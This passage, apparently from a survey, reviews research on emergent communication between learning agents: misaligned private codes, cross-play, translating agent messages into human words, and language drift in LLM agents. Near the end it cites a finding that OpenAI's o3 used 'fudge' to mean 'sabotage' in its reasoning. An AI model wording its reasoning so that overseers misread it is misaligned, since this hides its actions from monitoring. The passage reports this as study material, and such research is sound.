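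Alignment is a score for how similarly the agents interpret signals. Since a failure loses a point, a reward of 0.80 means success in about nine episodes out of ten. Pairs that had agreed on what the signals meant could work with a newcomer, but pairs that had disagreed generally could not. In those pairs, the newcomer hears signal A from both partners with opposite meanings and cannot tell which one is speaking.

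The third experiment's alignment of 0.68 is about what chance would produce. The two agents that never interact have the same partner, so they tend to adopt the same code. Each agrees with that partner half the time, which gives an average of (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 0.67 over the three pairs. When the two interact in a misaligned run, they always fail with each other but still succeed with their old partner, for an average reward of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If half the runs are misaligned, the average reward over all runs is 0.67. After 10,000 more episodes the reward was 0.71, so the agents had repaired very little of the misalignment.

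The codes stayed misaligned partly because an agent that changes its code starts to fail with its old partner. The learning rule also made change difficult, because by then the agents had stopped exploring and the reward totals for their signals reflected thousands of episodes. Agents that gave less weight to old rewards might have recovered, so this experiment doesn't show that misaligned codes are permanent.

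### Two codes or a misunderstanding?

It is debatable whether these agents misunderstand anything. With fixed roles, as in Kajić and colleagues' navigation task, one agent only sends and the other only receives. If they always succeed, the receiver's responses fit the sender's words perfectly, and there is nothing to misunderstand. The pair in the first table has two such codes, one for each sender, like a couple who each speak their own language and understand the other's. When agent 1 says A, the goal is on the left and agent 2 goes left, so the word has the right meaning in both the semantic and the pragmatic sense.

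This objection is correct about the individual messages, and "misunderstanding" is a poor name for them. But the agents' success still doesn't show that they share a meaning. A means "left" from agent 1 and "right" from agent 2, so a dictionary needs a separate entry for each sender. An engineer who read a log of both agents' messages with a single entry for A would get one agent's reports backwards. The comparison with the couple is also inexact, because each partner understands their own language, while agent 1 would misread its own messages if it received them.

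When two agents have fixed roles, success shows that their uses of a word fit together. Nobody can tell whether they would use it in the same way until each agent has learned the other's role. This limits what many studies can establish, since most early work on emergent communication gave agents separate roles, as *NeLLCom-X* (2024) points out.

### Comparing maps across roles and agents

If every agent has learned both roles, its maps are enough to test for agreement. For receivers without memory that get one word per episode, the calculation is short. Let sᵢ(g) be the word that agent i's sender map shows for a goal in cell g. Trace agent j's route after that word on its receiver map, and let h(g) be 1 if the route passes through g and 0 if it doesn't. The share of goals that agent j reaches using agent i's words is

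F(i, j) = Σ P(g) h(g),

where the sum runs over every cell where the goal can be.

If i and j are different agents, F is the pair's success rate in that direction. If they are the same agent, F compares its sender and receiver maps to predict how well it would do with a copy of itself. For the two agents in the first table, F is 1 in both directions between them and 0 for each agent with itself. A researcher who measured only the team's reward would miss the 0s.

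Another comparison counts the cells where two agents' receiver maps for the same word show the same best action. Kondylidis and colleagues' measure of intent is the equivalent for a game with no floor plan. On a floor plan, the count can understate or overstate how far the agents share a meaning. Two receivers may search the same room in opposite directions and reach the same goals, yet disagree in nearly every cell. They may also agree in every dead end because both turn back there whatever word they hear. Comparing the goals that each route reaches solves the first problem, and difference maps remove the second.

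Sender maps are the easiest to compare but may understate how well agents understand one another. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues measured how often two of their foraging agents sent the same word in the same situation. Pairs that had trained only with each other scored 0.215, slightly below the 0.25 expected if they chose among four words at random, and these agents almost always failed when paired with copies of themselves. Agents trained in groups of three scored only 0.527 but nearly always succeeded with their own copies. Agents can evidently understand words they wouldn't have chosen.

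### Symmetric agents with private languages

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, found that two agents did not develop one language even though they had the same design, played both roles and talked in both directions. In their game, one agent gets a fruit and the other gets two tools. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picks a tool, and both earn a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit. The program randomly selects which agent gets the fruit and which starts.

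By all the tests of signalling and listening, agents with memory really communicated. They picked the better tool in 97.4% of games, compared with 88.5% when they could not communicate. In 78% of games, each agent sent at least one message that clearly changed what the other did next. A classifier identified the fruit from the conversation 37% of the time, compared with about 6% for guesses based on how common each fruit was.

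Success fell to 67% when an agent played with its own copy. This is still better than chance, which could be because the two agents' codes partly overlapped, or because some tools are better for most fruits and an agent that knows this can do fairly well without understanding any messages. To separate these explanations, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained their classifier on conversations in which agent 1 had the fruit and agent 2 the tools, then tested it on the same fruits and tools with the roles reversed. Its accuracy dropped to chance, so the codes had little or nothing in common. The copies also did worse than agents that could not communicate, presumably because reading messages in the wrong code misled them.

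*Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) reports an even larger drop. Two agents each see half of an image and exchange messages, and then both must pick the right caption from ten. Pairs did well together, but each agent fell to 10%, the level of chance, when paired with a copy of itself. In groups of three, four, five, eight and ten, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with each other. The larger groups needed no more practice per agent than the smaller ones.

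Graesser and colleagues also joined two groups of ten agents that had trained separately, and let some agents play with members of the other group. After 200,000 more plays, agents from different groups that had never played together succeeded 65.6% of the time if play between the groups was twice as frequent as play within them, and 52.4% if it was half as frequent. When one group was larger, its language largely replaced the smaller group's. Agents using the larger group's old language could play almost perfectly with agents using the new one, while those using the smaller group's old language were close to chance. These agents changed established codes, unlike most of Kondylidis and colleagues' misaligned pairs. However, each group already had a common language, which may have made the change easier.

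### Why a third agent helps, and when it doesn't

Suppose there are exactly as many words as situations, agents use them consistently, and a receiver cannot tell who is speaking. If agent 3 always succeeds as a receiver with agents 1 and 2, those two must use the same word for each situation, because agent 3 has only one response to each word. By the same reasoning, agent 2's success as a receiver means that agents 1 and 3 must also match, so all three use the same word for each situation. Agent 1 responds correctly to agent 2's words, which are also its own, so it would understand a copy of itself.

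This reasoning does not depend on there being only two states. Kondylidis and colleagues reached the same conclusions with three states and three actions, and in a game where one state carried larger rewards and penalties than the other. They conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents, each able to interact with every other.

Calling the conditions "necessary" is too strong. About half of the paper's own pairs agreed by luck, so the conditions are at most necessary to guarantee agreement, and only for agents that learn in this way. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues got a common language from just two agents by letting each one practise with a copy of itself.

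All the agents may have to send alike even if some of them never interact. In a ring of five where each agent talks only to its two neighbours, any two agents who share a listener must send alike. Agents 1 and 3 share listener 2, agents 3 and 5 share listener 4, agents 5 and 2 share listener 1, and agents 2 and 4 share listener 3, so all five must send alike. In a ring of four, agents 1 and 3 must send alike, and so must agents 2 and 4, but the two pairs can use different codes because no shared listener links them. The same thing happened with the three agents, two of whom never interacted.

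The two conditions aren't sufficient if there are spare words. With six words for "left" and "right", each of three agents could use its own pair. Each agent would learn to respond to the four words that the others use, and every conversation would succeed. No agent would need to understand its own two words, because it would never hear them. Kondylidis and colleagues' agents could invent new signals, but they forgot any that they had not used in their last 20 episodes, and their vocabularies shrank to about two signals.

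In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) gave their agents 100 words. The speaker sends one word to pick out an image from a small set. Any two agents can be paired, and either can speak. In one version, with pairs of everyday images, ten agents reached 99.1% success, but two agents chose the same word for the same scene only 54% of the time. When listeners also learned to imitate the speaker's choice of word, agreement rose to 94%.

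Agents agreed on words much less often when their roles were fixed. The researchers compared ten agents that alternated roles with five permanent speakers and five permanent listeners, and trained both groups on pictures of faces until they reached 95% success. Two speakers chose the same word 74% of the time in the first group and 16% in the second, a difference that the success rate alone didn't show. The permanent speakers relied on different parts of the vocabulary, and the listeners learned them all. This took about 20 million interactions, compared with 500,000 for the agents that alternated.

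A newcomer can join a group whose members use different codes, as long as those codes don't use the same word for different things. Toquebiau and colleagues added a new listener to groups of 100 agents and counted the interactions it needed to reach 95% success. It needed about 10,000 on average in groups that had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 in those that had imitated most strongly and agreed most. A newcomer's success is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning, and the time it takes to succeed is more informative. The method also worked with 1,000 agents, which reached 95.9% success and 92.0% agreement.

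Sparse networks make agreement harder. In a ring of 15, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found that agents that had not practised with their own copies could sound more like an agent they had never met than like their own partner. This fits the reasoning about shared listeners. Agents two places apart share a listener, but neighbours are linked only through a chain of at least seven shared listeners, so small differences can build up.

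Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, also found local dialects in rings, here of ten agents. The same agent could use completely different vocabularies when speaking and listening. Adding links across the ring led the agents towards a common code. Agents in the ring earned the highest average reward of any network tested, but the reward included a penalty for repeating the same action too often. Dubova and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned to vary their actions well but coordinate badly, so their high scores are poor evidence that the dialects worked.

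### Partners from separate training runs

Researchers can also pair agents that weren't trained together, which they call cross-play. This tests whether the task itself leads agents to one particular code. Tasks usually don't do this if sending a word carries no penalty and words have no built-in meaning. If two teams each have a perfect code, chosen at random, with n words for n equally common situations, a sender from one team and a receiver from the other will succeed on average one time in n, the same as guessing.

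Two teams that fail in cross-play may still divide up the world the same way, but use different words for the same categories. To check, a researcher can try every way of renaming one team's words (24 ways for four words) and see whether any makes the two teams' maps match. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) automated this search in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*. Their algorithm compares policies from separate runs and learns the renaming that makes them most similar.

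It then trains new agents with partners whose messages it has shuffled according to these renamings, so that the agents can't rely on arbitrary choices. If all words were interchangeable, the agents would have nothing left to rely on. Bullard and colleagues therefore changed the game so that a robot communicates by moving to a cell on a grid, which uses energy at every step, and a camera has to guess the message from where the robot stops. They also made some messages much more common than others.

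Suppose three goals have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and three signals take 0, 1 and 2 units of energy to send. There are six ways to give each goal its own signal, and all of them convey the goal perfectly. Giving lower-energy signals to more common goals uses 0.67 units on average, the least of the six, while the reverse order uses 1.33. Agents that have never met can therefore arrive at the same code. If two signals take the same energy, the agents have no basis for giving them different meanings and have to treat them as one. In Bullard and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm found the code that independent agents could share, and did as well as a method that was given a list of the interchangeable signals in advance.

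Strangers can also agree on a code when they meet. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) describes a game that starts with a teaching phase, in which a teacher and a student see the same items and the teacher sends a symbol for each. The teacher then sees an item hidden from the student and sends a symbol to identify it. The researchers shuffled the symbols for every training episode, so memorising a fixed code was useless. This improved the agents' performance with strangers, as did a second method that randomly replaced some messages. For agents like these, a sender map averaged over many episodes could look random even if teacher and student agreed perfectly within each one. A researcher would need a separate map for each episode, drawn after the teaching phase.

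### Learning a partner's language

Some agents start with different languages and learn to translate. In Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Language Learning Through Acting*, each agent has its own names for the cells of a grid and keeps a table of probabilities that a partner's word means the same as one of its own. Suppose an agent calls the four cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, and already knows that its partner's word A means 2. When it first hears C, it gives cells 1, 3 and 4 a probability of 1/3 each. It then goes to cell 1. If it gets the reward for a correct translation, it knows that C means 1. Otherwise, it rules out cell 1 and gives cells 3 and 4 a probability of 1/2 each.

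This table compares two sender maps, and one of the agents builds it as it acts. It converges on the right translation because the reward shows whether each guess was correct. Goldman and colleagues note that if the agents see only a joint reward, they may coordinate and earn the maximum without interpreting every message correctly. One agent's gain can offset the other's loss, so the total is what both expected. About two decades before Kondylidis and colleagues, Goldman and colleagues had described how agents could succeed without understanding each other, but they didn't regard it as a problem.

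*Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment* (2006) defines agents as having learned to communicate once they act as well from then on as they would with a common language, whether or not their translations are correct. For example, two agents looking for treasure can ignore the names of places they never need to visit. This definition is reasonable for a designer who cares only about the present task and team, but poor for someone who wants to add an agent, swap roles or read the log.

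Justus (2026), in *Grounded Communication Policies in Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most current systems have no explicit representation of whether agents understand a message in the same way. Such systems would not detect that agents were succeeding without a shared meaning. Justus proposes training a separate communication policy to establish common ground before and during a task, but this is a research plan and has no results yet.

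Goldman and colleagues also state a condition under which agents can correct a wrong translation. Whenever an agent favours a wrong reading of a message, its later observations must make the true reading more likely than the favoured one. Agents that know the rules of their task can often meet this condition, because they can infer something about what their partner saw or did from an unexpected outcome. Kondylidis and colleagues' agents don't know which action fits which state, and a misaligned pair gets the full reward every time. Neither agent observes anything that counts against its reading until one of them meets a new partner.

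## Putting human words to messages

Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein's agents built a dictionary between their own words and a partner's. People can similarly build a dictionary between agents' messages and human words after training, or they can train the agents from the start to use words that people know. Both methods can produce readable messages, but the receiver may still respond in a way that doesn't fit the human wording.

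### Matching beliefs

Andreas and colleagues took the first route. Their agents exchanged vectors of 64 numbers, and there were no parallel texts to learn a translation from. But the researchers had records of people talking to each other while playing the same games. Since people and agents faced the same situations, the researchers could compare what a person's message and an agent's message each implied about the sender's situation.

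They wrote β(z, x_b) for the semantic meaning of message z when the listener sees x_b. The score of a phrase z′ as a translation of z is

q(z, z′) = E[KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average covers situations in which the agent would send z and a person would say z′. A score of zero means that both messages always produce the same belief, and the best translation is the phrase with the lowest score.

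Word K from the building with four rooms shows how this works. After K, the goal is in room 1 with probability 2/3 and in room 2 with probability 1/3. Suppose the listener sees nothing useful and people have three phrases:

| Phrase | Belief it produces | Divergence from K (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Room 1" | room 1 for certain | infinite |
| "North side" | rooms 1 and 2 equally likely | 0.057 |
| "In the building" | all four rooms equally likely | 0.750 |

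The translator picks "north side". "Room 1" is the worst choice, even though room 1 is the most likely place, because it rules out another room that is possible given K. The criterion therefore ranks a vague phrase above a precise one that may be false.

A more conventional method, which Andreas and colleagues call direct translation, picks the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends the message. If people usually say "in the building" no matter where the goal is, direct translation picks that phrase for every message, including K.

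Matching beliefs can also find a phrase that fits even if people rarely use it. For example, some drivers might report their position on the map, and others their position relative to a landmark. If the agents' messages match one group's strategy exactly and the two groups use different phrases, the method translates every message into that group's phrases, even if the group is small.

### Estimating the score

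The exact score requires a sum over every situation that either player could be in, which is usually too many. Andreas and colleagues estimated it by sampling:

1. Draw a situation for each player, x_a and x_b, as the game would produce them.
2. Draw some distractors, which are other situations the sender might be in, given what the listener sees.
3. Calculate how likely the message and the phrase are in the true situation and in each distractor. Turn these numbers into two beliefs over this short list and compute their divergence.
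4. Repeat for many samples and average the results, giving more weight to situations where both the message and the phrase are likely.
5. Do this for every phrase and keep the one with the lowest average.

Step 3 needs a model of each language. For the human language, the researchers trained a network on the game records to predict phrases from situations. The agents' messages depended on memory as well as the current observation, so the researchers trained another network to imitate them from the current observation alone. The dictionary translates this second network's messages, so it will miss anything in the agents' own messages that reflects earlier events.

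### What the guarantee covers

The score doesn't measure the receiver's actions, so a good translation might still lead to bad decisions. But Andreas and colleagues proved that if the score is at most D, a rational receiver given the translation gets at most √(2D) less expected reward than one that understands the original.

The proof has three steps:

1. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D means that the two beliefs differ by at most δ = √(D/2) in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.
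2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the belief by δ changes the expected reward of any action by at most δ.
3. Under the translated belief, the action that was best under the original belief looks worse by at most δ. The receiver picks an action that looks at least as good, and its true value may be lower than it looks by another δ. The total loss is at most 2δ, or √(2D).

For K and "north side", the limit is √(2 × 0.057), or about 0.34. Suppose the receiver can search one room and gets a reward of 1 if the goal is there. After K, it searches room 1 and succeeds two times in three. After "north side", rooms 1 and 2 look equally good. If it picks room 2, it succeeds only one time in three, so it loses 0.33, just under the theorem's limit.

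When D is above 0.5, the limit is greater than 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. This happens in the shapes example, where translating "hexagon" as "many" has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions. The sender sends one message, the receiver takes one action, and the reward depends only on that action and the two observations. The receiver must also hold the belief that the phrase ought to produce and choose the best action for that belief, and a trained network may do neither. A receiver that ignores every message earns the same reward under any translation, so an unchanged reward doesn't show that a translation is correct.

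### Translating between drivers

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on a driving game and two referential games, one with colours and one with photographs of birds. In both referential games, translating by matching beliefs worked better than direct translation or random phrases, whether the speaker was a person or an agent. For colours, a simulated human listener did slightly better with the agents' translated messages than with human ones, perhaps because the agents had found a better way to tell colours apart.

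In the driving game, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without colliding. Pairs of people played 382 games on five road layouts, using messages of one to three words. The researchers kept 100 games for testing.

The first test measured belief. A listener got a translated message and two possible situations, and had to guess which one the sender had been in:

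| Translation | Person to agent | Agent to simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| **Random phrase or message** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Direct** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Matching beliefs** | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Matching beliefs was clearly the best method, but it scored only 0.57, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Direct translation did worse than guessing. Without translation, agents scored 0.85 with each other's messages, and the simulated person scored 0.77 with human ones. The simulated person was a model that matched real people's judgments 77% of the time in this game.

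The second test measured behaviour. The researchers replayed a person's recorded moves and messages, translated the messages for an agent, and let the agent drive the other car. The average reward was 1.54 with matched beliefs, 1.49 with direct translation and 1.35 with random translation. Matched beliefs and direct translation had the same task completion rate, 0.67. Two agents with a common language averaged 1.93, but some of that difference may arise because a recorded person can't respond to the agent, rather than from translation.

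The replay shows that translations helped the agent somewhat, but not that the agent understood any particular phrase in its ordinary sense. To check one phrase, a researcher could fix the agent's position and memory, insert the vector that translates "at the corner", and see whether the agent brakes when the corner is in its path but not when the corner is elsewhere. Repeating this test from every cell would produce a receiver map.

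More recently, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, applied machine translation to messages from referential games, using methods that learn without parallel data (paired sentences in the two languages). They describe this as the first such translation of emergent messages, although Andreas and colleagues had no parallel data either and linked the two languages through game situations. Messages were easier to translate when the task involved a greater variety of meanings, and harder to interpret when the task was difficult but offered little variety.

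### Rules that a program can find

A message made of several symbols may have parts that a dictionary of whole messages would hide. The algorithm of Vanderplaetse and colleagues looks for these parts in four steps. Suppose a sender uses these messages for goals in four rooms:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper** | 5-2-7 | 5-4-7 |
| **Lower** | 5-2-9 | 5-4-9 |

1. The algorithm groups the messages by one property, such as left or right.
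2. In each group, it finds the positions where every message has the same symbol. The left group always has 5 in first place and 2 in second, and the right group has 5 and 4.
3. If several positions change together from group to group, it records them as a combination.
4. It discards positions that are the same in all groups, such as the 5.

The remaining rule is that a 2 in second place means left and a 4 means right. Grouping by upper and lower gives a rule for the third place. The researcher has to list the properties, including derived ones such as "both shapes are filled", because the algorithm cannot find a rule about an unlisted property.

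Vanderplaetse and colleagues trained ten senders and ten receivers on each of two sets of images. The first has drawings of two shapes in one of four arrangements, such as side by side, with 100 combinations in all. The second has photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas and wheels. They also tried three ways of passing image features to the agents:

| | Drawings | Photographs |
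|---|---|---|
| **Receiver picks the right image** | 24–36% | 94–95% |
| **Topographic similarity** | 0.13–0.24 | about 0 |
| **Rules per sender** | 6–10 | 12–25 |

In one version with drawings, seven of the ten message positions never changed. The other three showed, for example, whether both shapes were filled, but no rule concerned how the shapes were arranged. If the messages left this out, the receiver could not tell apart two drawings that differed only in arrangement, which would help explain its poor results.

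The agents communicated far better about photographs than about drawings, but their messages about photographs were harder to break into parts. For one sender, a long combination of symbols stood for skateboarding as a whole. The algorithm still found more rules for photographs, so the number of rules is a poor measure of how readable a language is.

The rules also describe only the sender's usual habits. For the drawings, the researchers discarded any message that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for a combination. A single remaining exception still breaks a rule, because every message in a group must have the same symbol in that position.

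The algorithm uses only the images and the senders' messages, so its rules, like a sender map, don't show how receivers respond. A receiver might rely on the third symbol and ignore the second. The obvious test is to change 2 to 4 in a message, keep the rest the same, and check whether the receiver switches from an image on the left to one on the right.

### Teaching agents a human vocabulary

The second route makes decoding unnecessary if the agents learn what they are taught. In their study of language-augmented agents, Toquebiau and colleagues wrote a program that describes what each agent sees. In a predator–prey game on a grid, its vocabulary was "prey", "north", "south", "east", "west" and "center", which allows descriptions such as "Prey North".

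The agents learned to act through reinforcement learning. At the same time, they learned through a captioning objective to describe their own observations as the program would. A third objective trained them to encode a description and its matching observations as similar vectors, and mismatched pairs as different vectors. The captioning objective keeps the sender's words close to human usage throughout training, but only reward determines how a receiver acts on them.

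Across five tasks, these agents outperformed three kinds of agents with emergent codes, and agents without messages did worst. The human-language messages averaged 1.19 words, while each emergent message consisted of two or four real numbers.

Agents that learned to describe their observations but never exchanged messages did better than agents that did neither, so some of this advantage did not come from communication. Learning the words seems to have helped them notice what mattered in the game. Higher reward alone therefore doesn't show that a receiver understands "north".

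Mixed teams provide better evidence. Toquebiau and colleagues assembled teams of four agents from up to four separate training runs and tested each arrangement for 25,000 episodes. Agents that had learned human words had the highest success rate in every arrangement, and it fell only moderately when they were mixed. Mixing caused a clear drop both for agents with emergent codes and for agents whose vectors had been trained to resemble encoded human descriptions. This suggests that resembling human language is not enough for separately trained agents to work together.

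The researchers also tested the receiver directly. They put agents in an empty grid, inserted a message that placed the prey in the north, south, east or west, and compared the probability of each action with its probability when there was no message:

c(a) = π(a | x, m) / π(a | x, no message) − 1

The agents tended to move towards the place named in the message, though the effect of "west" was less clear. Toquebiau and colleagues explain that these agents already favoured moving left when they received no message. Their measure makes the effect of "west" look even weaker because it divides the change in probability by the baseline probability. If "north" raised the probability of going up from 0.1 to 0.3, the measure would be +2. If "west" raised the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.7, it would be only +0.4, although both words added 0.2.

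This is a receiver test with human words, and it supports their ordinary meaning. But "the prey is in the north" and "go up" predict the same move from most of the grid. As in the corridor, only a test at the edge, here the top row, could distinguish the two readings.

An agent might understand a report of the prey's location and still go somewhere else. Predators have to coordinate, so one of them may do better by cutting off the prey's escape to the south. A policy map for a single receiver could make this look like a misunderstanding.

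### Messages made from plans

Designers can also control what a message is based on without choosing its words. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, two agents have to reach two different goals in a gridworld, and each can see only nearby cells. Before sending a message, an agent uses its policy and a learned model to simulate its next three steps. Another network compresses this path into eight symbols, each from a vocabulary of eight. In the rival method, the agents send a single bit and have to invent its meaning.

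| Success rate | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **One invented bit** | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| **Plan messages** | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The plan messages were far more successful, but they also had far more capacity. Eight symbols with eight options each can carry 24 bits. When the researchers tried longer invented messages, almost all failed to reach 1% success, so extra capacity alone did not help.

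The baseline without messages has a success rate of 0.0%, which is suspiciously low. Two agents wandering at random on the 10 × 10 grid would occupy both goals in about two of every 10,000 steps, so they should succeed in a few of every hundred 200-step episodes. The baseline's lower rate suggests that training went wrong, not just that the agents lacked information.

The messages may also not be plans in the ordinary sense. The published method trains the whole system on reward and has no stated objective that compares the imagined steps with what the agent later does. The network could therefore use the "imagination" module as extra computing power and send something other than a plan. People can't read the messages either, because the eight symbols have no translations into human words.

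A researcher could test the sender by using a probe to predict its next three moves from the message. To test the receiver, the researcher could replace the message with one from an otherwise similar situation in which the sender was heading for the other goal. If the receiver treats the message as a plan, it should change its own goal.

The researchers examined receivers' responses only for the one-bit signal. In a 6 × 6 grid where agents could see everything, agent 1 moved up 13.5% of the time after a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. But when the researchers replaced every message with 0, success fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%, so the difference in moves may have come partly from the situations in which the partner sent each bit.

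### Two earlier ways to ground messages

In 2021, two groups tried to give messages more structure than arbitrary symbols have. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues represented each word as a point in a continuous space, whose position was learned in training. Ordinary discrete symbols are all equally different from one another, but in a learned space words with similar meanings can be close together, so a small transmission error is likely to produce a similar word.

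In one task, a speaker directed a listener to one of nine landmarks, arranged in three clusters. The learned words for landmarks in the same cluster moved close together. When the channel was noisy, agents using learned words had a median reward of −100, compared with −132 for agents using ordinary symbols.

Tucker and colleagues then tested the receiver in another task by replacing the sender's message with blends of two words, changing the mix in steps of 10%. The receiver often went to a place between the two words' destinations, and an equal blend could send it halfway between them. For this receiver, distances between words corresponded to distances on the floor. This test would not be possible with ordinary symbols, because there is no valid word between two of them.

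To connect the space with English, the researchers trained agents on a game with ten kinds of images, using vectors from a language model as the words. The agents also saw 100 examples of images with the right words. The researchers left two kinds of image out of training, always one animal and one vehicle. They then gave the listener captions written by people. It picked the correct image from two 70% of the time for familiar kinds and 56% for new ones (chance is 50%). New English phrases therefore had some of their ordinary meaning for the listener, but not much when the images were also new.

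People also tried to interpret words that agents had invented without any English. They saw a plot of eight words with English labels and an unlabelled ninth, and chose which of two images the ninth word described. They were right 70% of the time. One image always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so they only needed to see which group of labelled words was closer to the ninth word. The game had encouraged these groups by giving agents partial reward for confusing two animals or two vehicles. The result shows that people could tell "some animal" from "some vehicle", but not whether they could tell a cat from a dog.

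Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, tied messages to what the sender sees. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Each agent used one to learn to compress its view into a short message from which its own decoder could recover the view's main features. The agents used reward only to learn how to respond to messages.

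The method worked well in three games. In the first, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one. In the second, three agents searched for a goal, and in the third, two agents told each other which image they saw:

| | Doors: average reward | Search: average steps | Images: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 0.123 | 169.0 | 0.082 |
| **Messages learned from reward** | 0.174 | 184.8 | 0.099 |
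| **Extra training to signal and listen** | 0.729 | 158.0 | 0.142 |
| **Autoencoded messages** | 0.984 | 103.5 | 0.348 |

Lin and colleagues call the result a common language, but say that agents need not use the same symbols for the same things. Each agent trains its own autoencoder, so a receiver may have to learn a separate code for every sender. A message can therefore be firmly connected to the world without being readable or part of a shared code.

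When the researchers grouped the messages from the door game, one group matched moments when the red door was open. The second agent's actions also became much more predictable once the first had opened that door. These results fit the gloss "the red door is open", but the door and the message changed together. A better test would be to send a message from that group while the red door was still closed. The doors are on opposite sides of the room and each agent sees only a 3 × 3 area, so a partner waiting at the blue door could not see whether the red door was open. If it opened the blue door, the message would have caused the mistake.

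### When the words are already English

Language-model agents begin with human words, but those words may not keep their usual meanings. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. On tasks new to the models, this training changed their language more than training on examples did. Initially identical models trained on the same task with different random seeds became less able to understand one another. The paper also proves that limiting language drift in this kind of training limits the expected reward.

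Changes like these can be hard to spot when a familiar word takes on a new meaning. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. Someone who read "fudge" in its ordinary sense would have thought the model was describing something less serious.

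Schoenegger and colleagues propose testing words one at a time. Suppose one agent tells another to "flag high-risk cases". Both agents judge the same sample of cases and say whether "high-risk" applies, doesn't apply or is undecided. The test counts how often one says yes and the other no, then uses that count to calculate an upper limit on the true rate of contradiction. A word is certified only if this limit is below a threshold. With a 5% threshold and a 95% confidence level, a word needs at least 52 cases that both agents decide, even if they never contradict each other. Agents then use only certified words for important decisions.

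In simulations with six colour words, this kept disagreement at about 2%:

| Difference between the agents | Disagreement, all words | Disagreement, certified words | Average number of certified words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None except random errors** | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| **Moderate** | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| **Large** | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The test is so strict that it certified fewer than four of the six words on average, even when the agents used every word in the same way. In the last row, it certified no words in 95 of 100 runs, so the low disagreement there comes from the other five runs. With fine-tuned language models that moderated online content, the method reduced disagreement by 51%.

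This test is close to comparing two sender maps, since it shows whether the agents apply a word to the same cases. But an agent could agree about every high-risk case and still fail to flag any. The test also assumes that the agents' answers match how they would act in normal use.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* tested the receiver instead, using reversed messages that kept the original citations and step-by-step form. In all 11 combinations of receiver and question set, replacing a correct conclusion with a wrong one lowered accuracy, and correcting a wrong one raised it. When the researchers changed only the final answer and one sentence that stated it, the effect was significant in four of nine combinations. The receivers therefore treated "the answer is X" as a claim about the answer, though the reasoning around it also affected them.

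A control for a test like this has to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of there being a message at all. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* describes a design with seven versions of each prompt, including versions with the partner's real message, no message, unrelated text presented as the partner's message, and the partner's words attributed to the agent itself.

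The researchers who reversed conclusions found that some other words had much less effect than a person might expect. When they relabelled a teammate's message as "unverified tool output", the receivers still abandoned correct answers for wrong ones at about the same rate, although people would normally rely less on a result marked "unverified". An explicit instruction to give priority to the evidence did not reduce the rate either. Some of these comparisons had too few cases to rule out a small effect.
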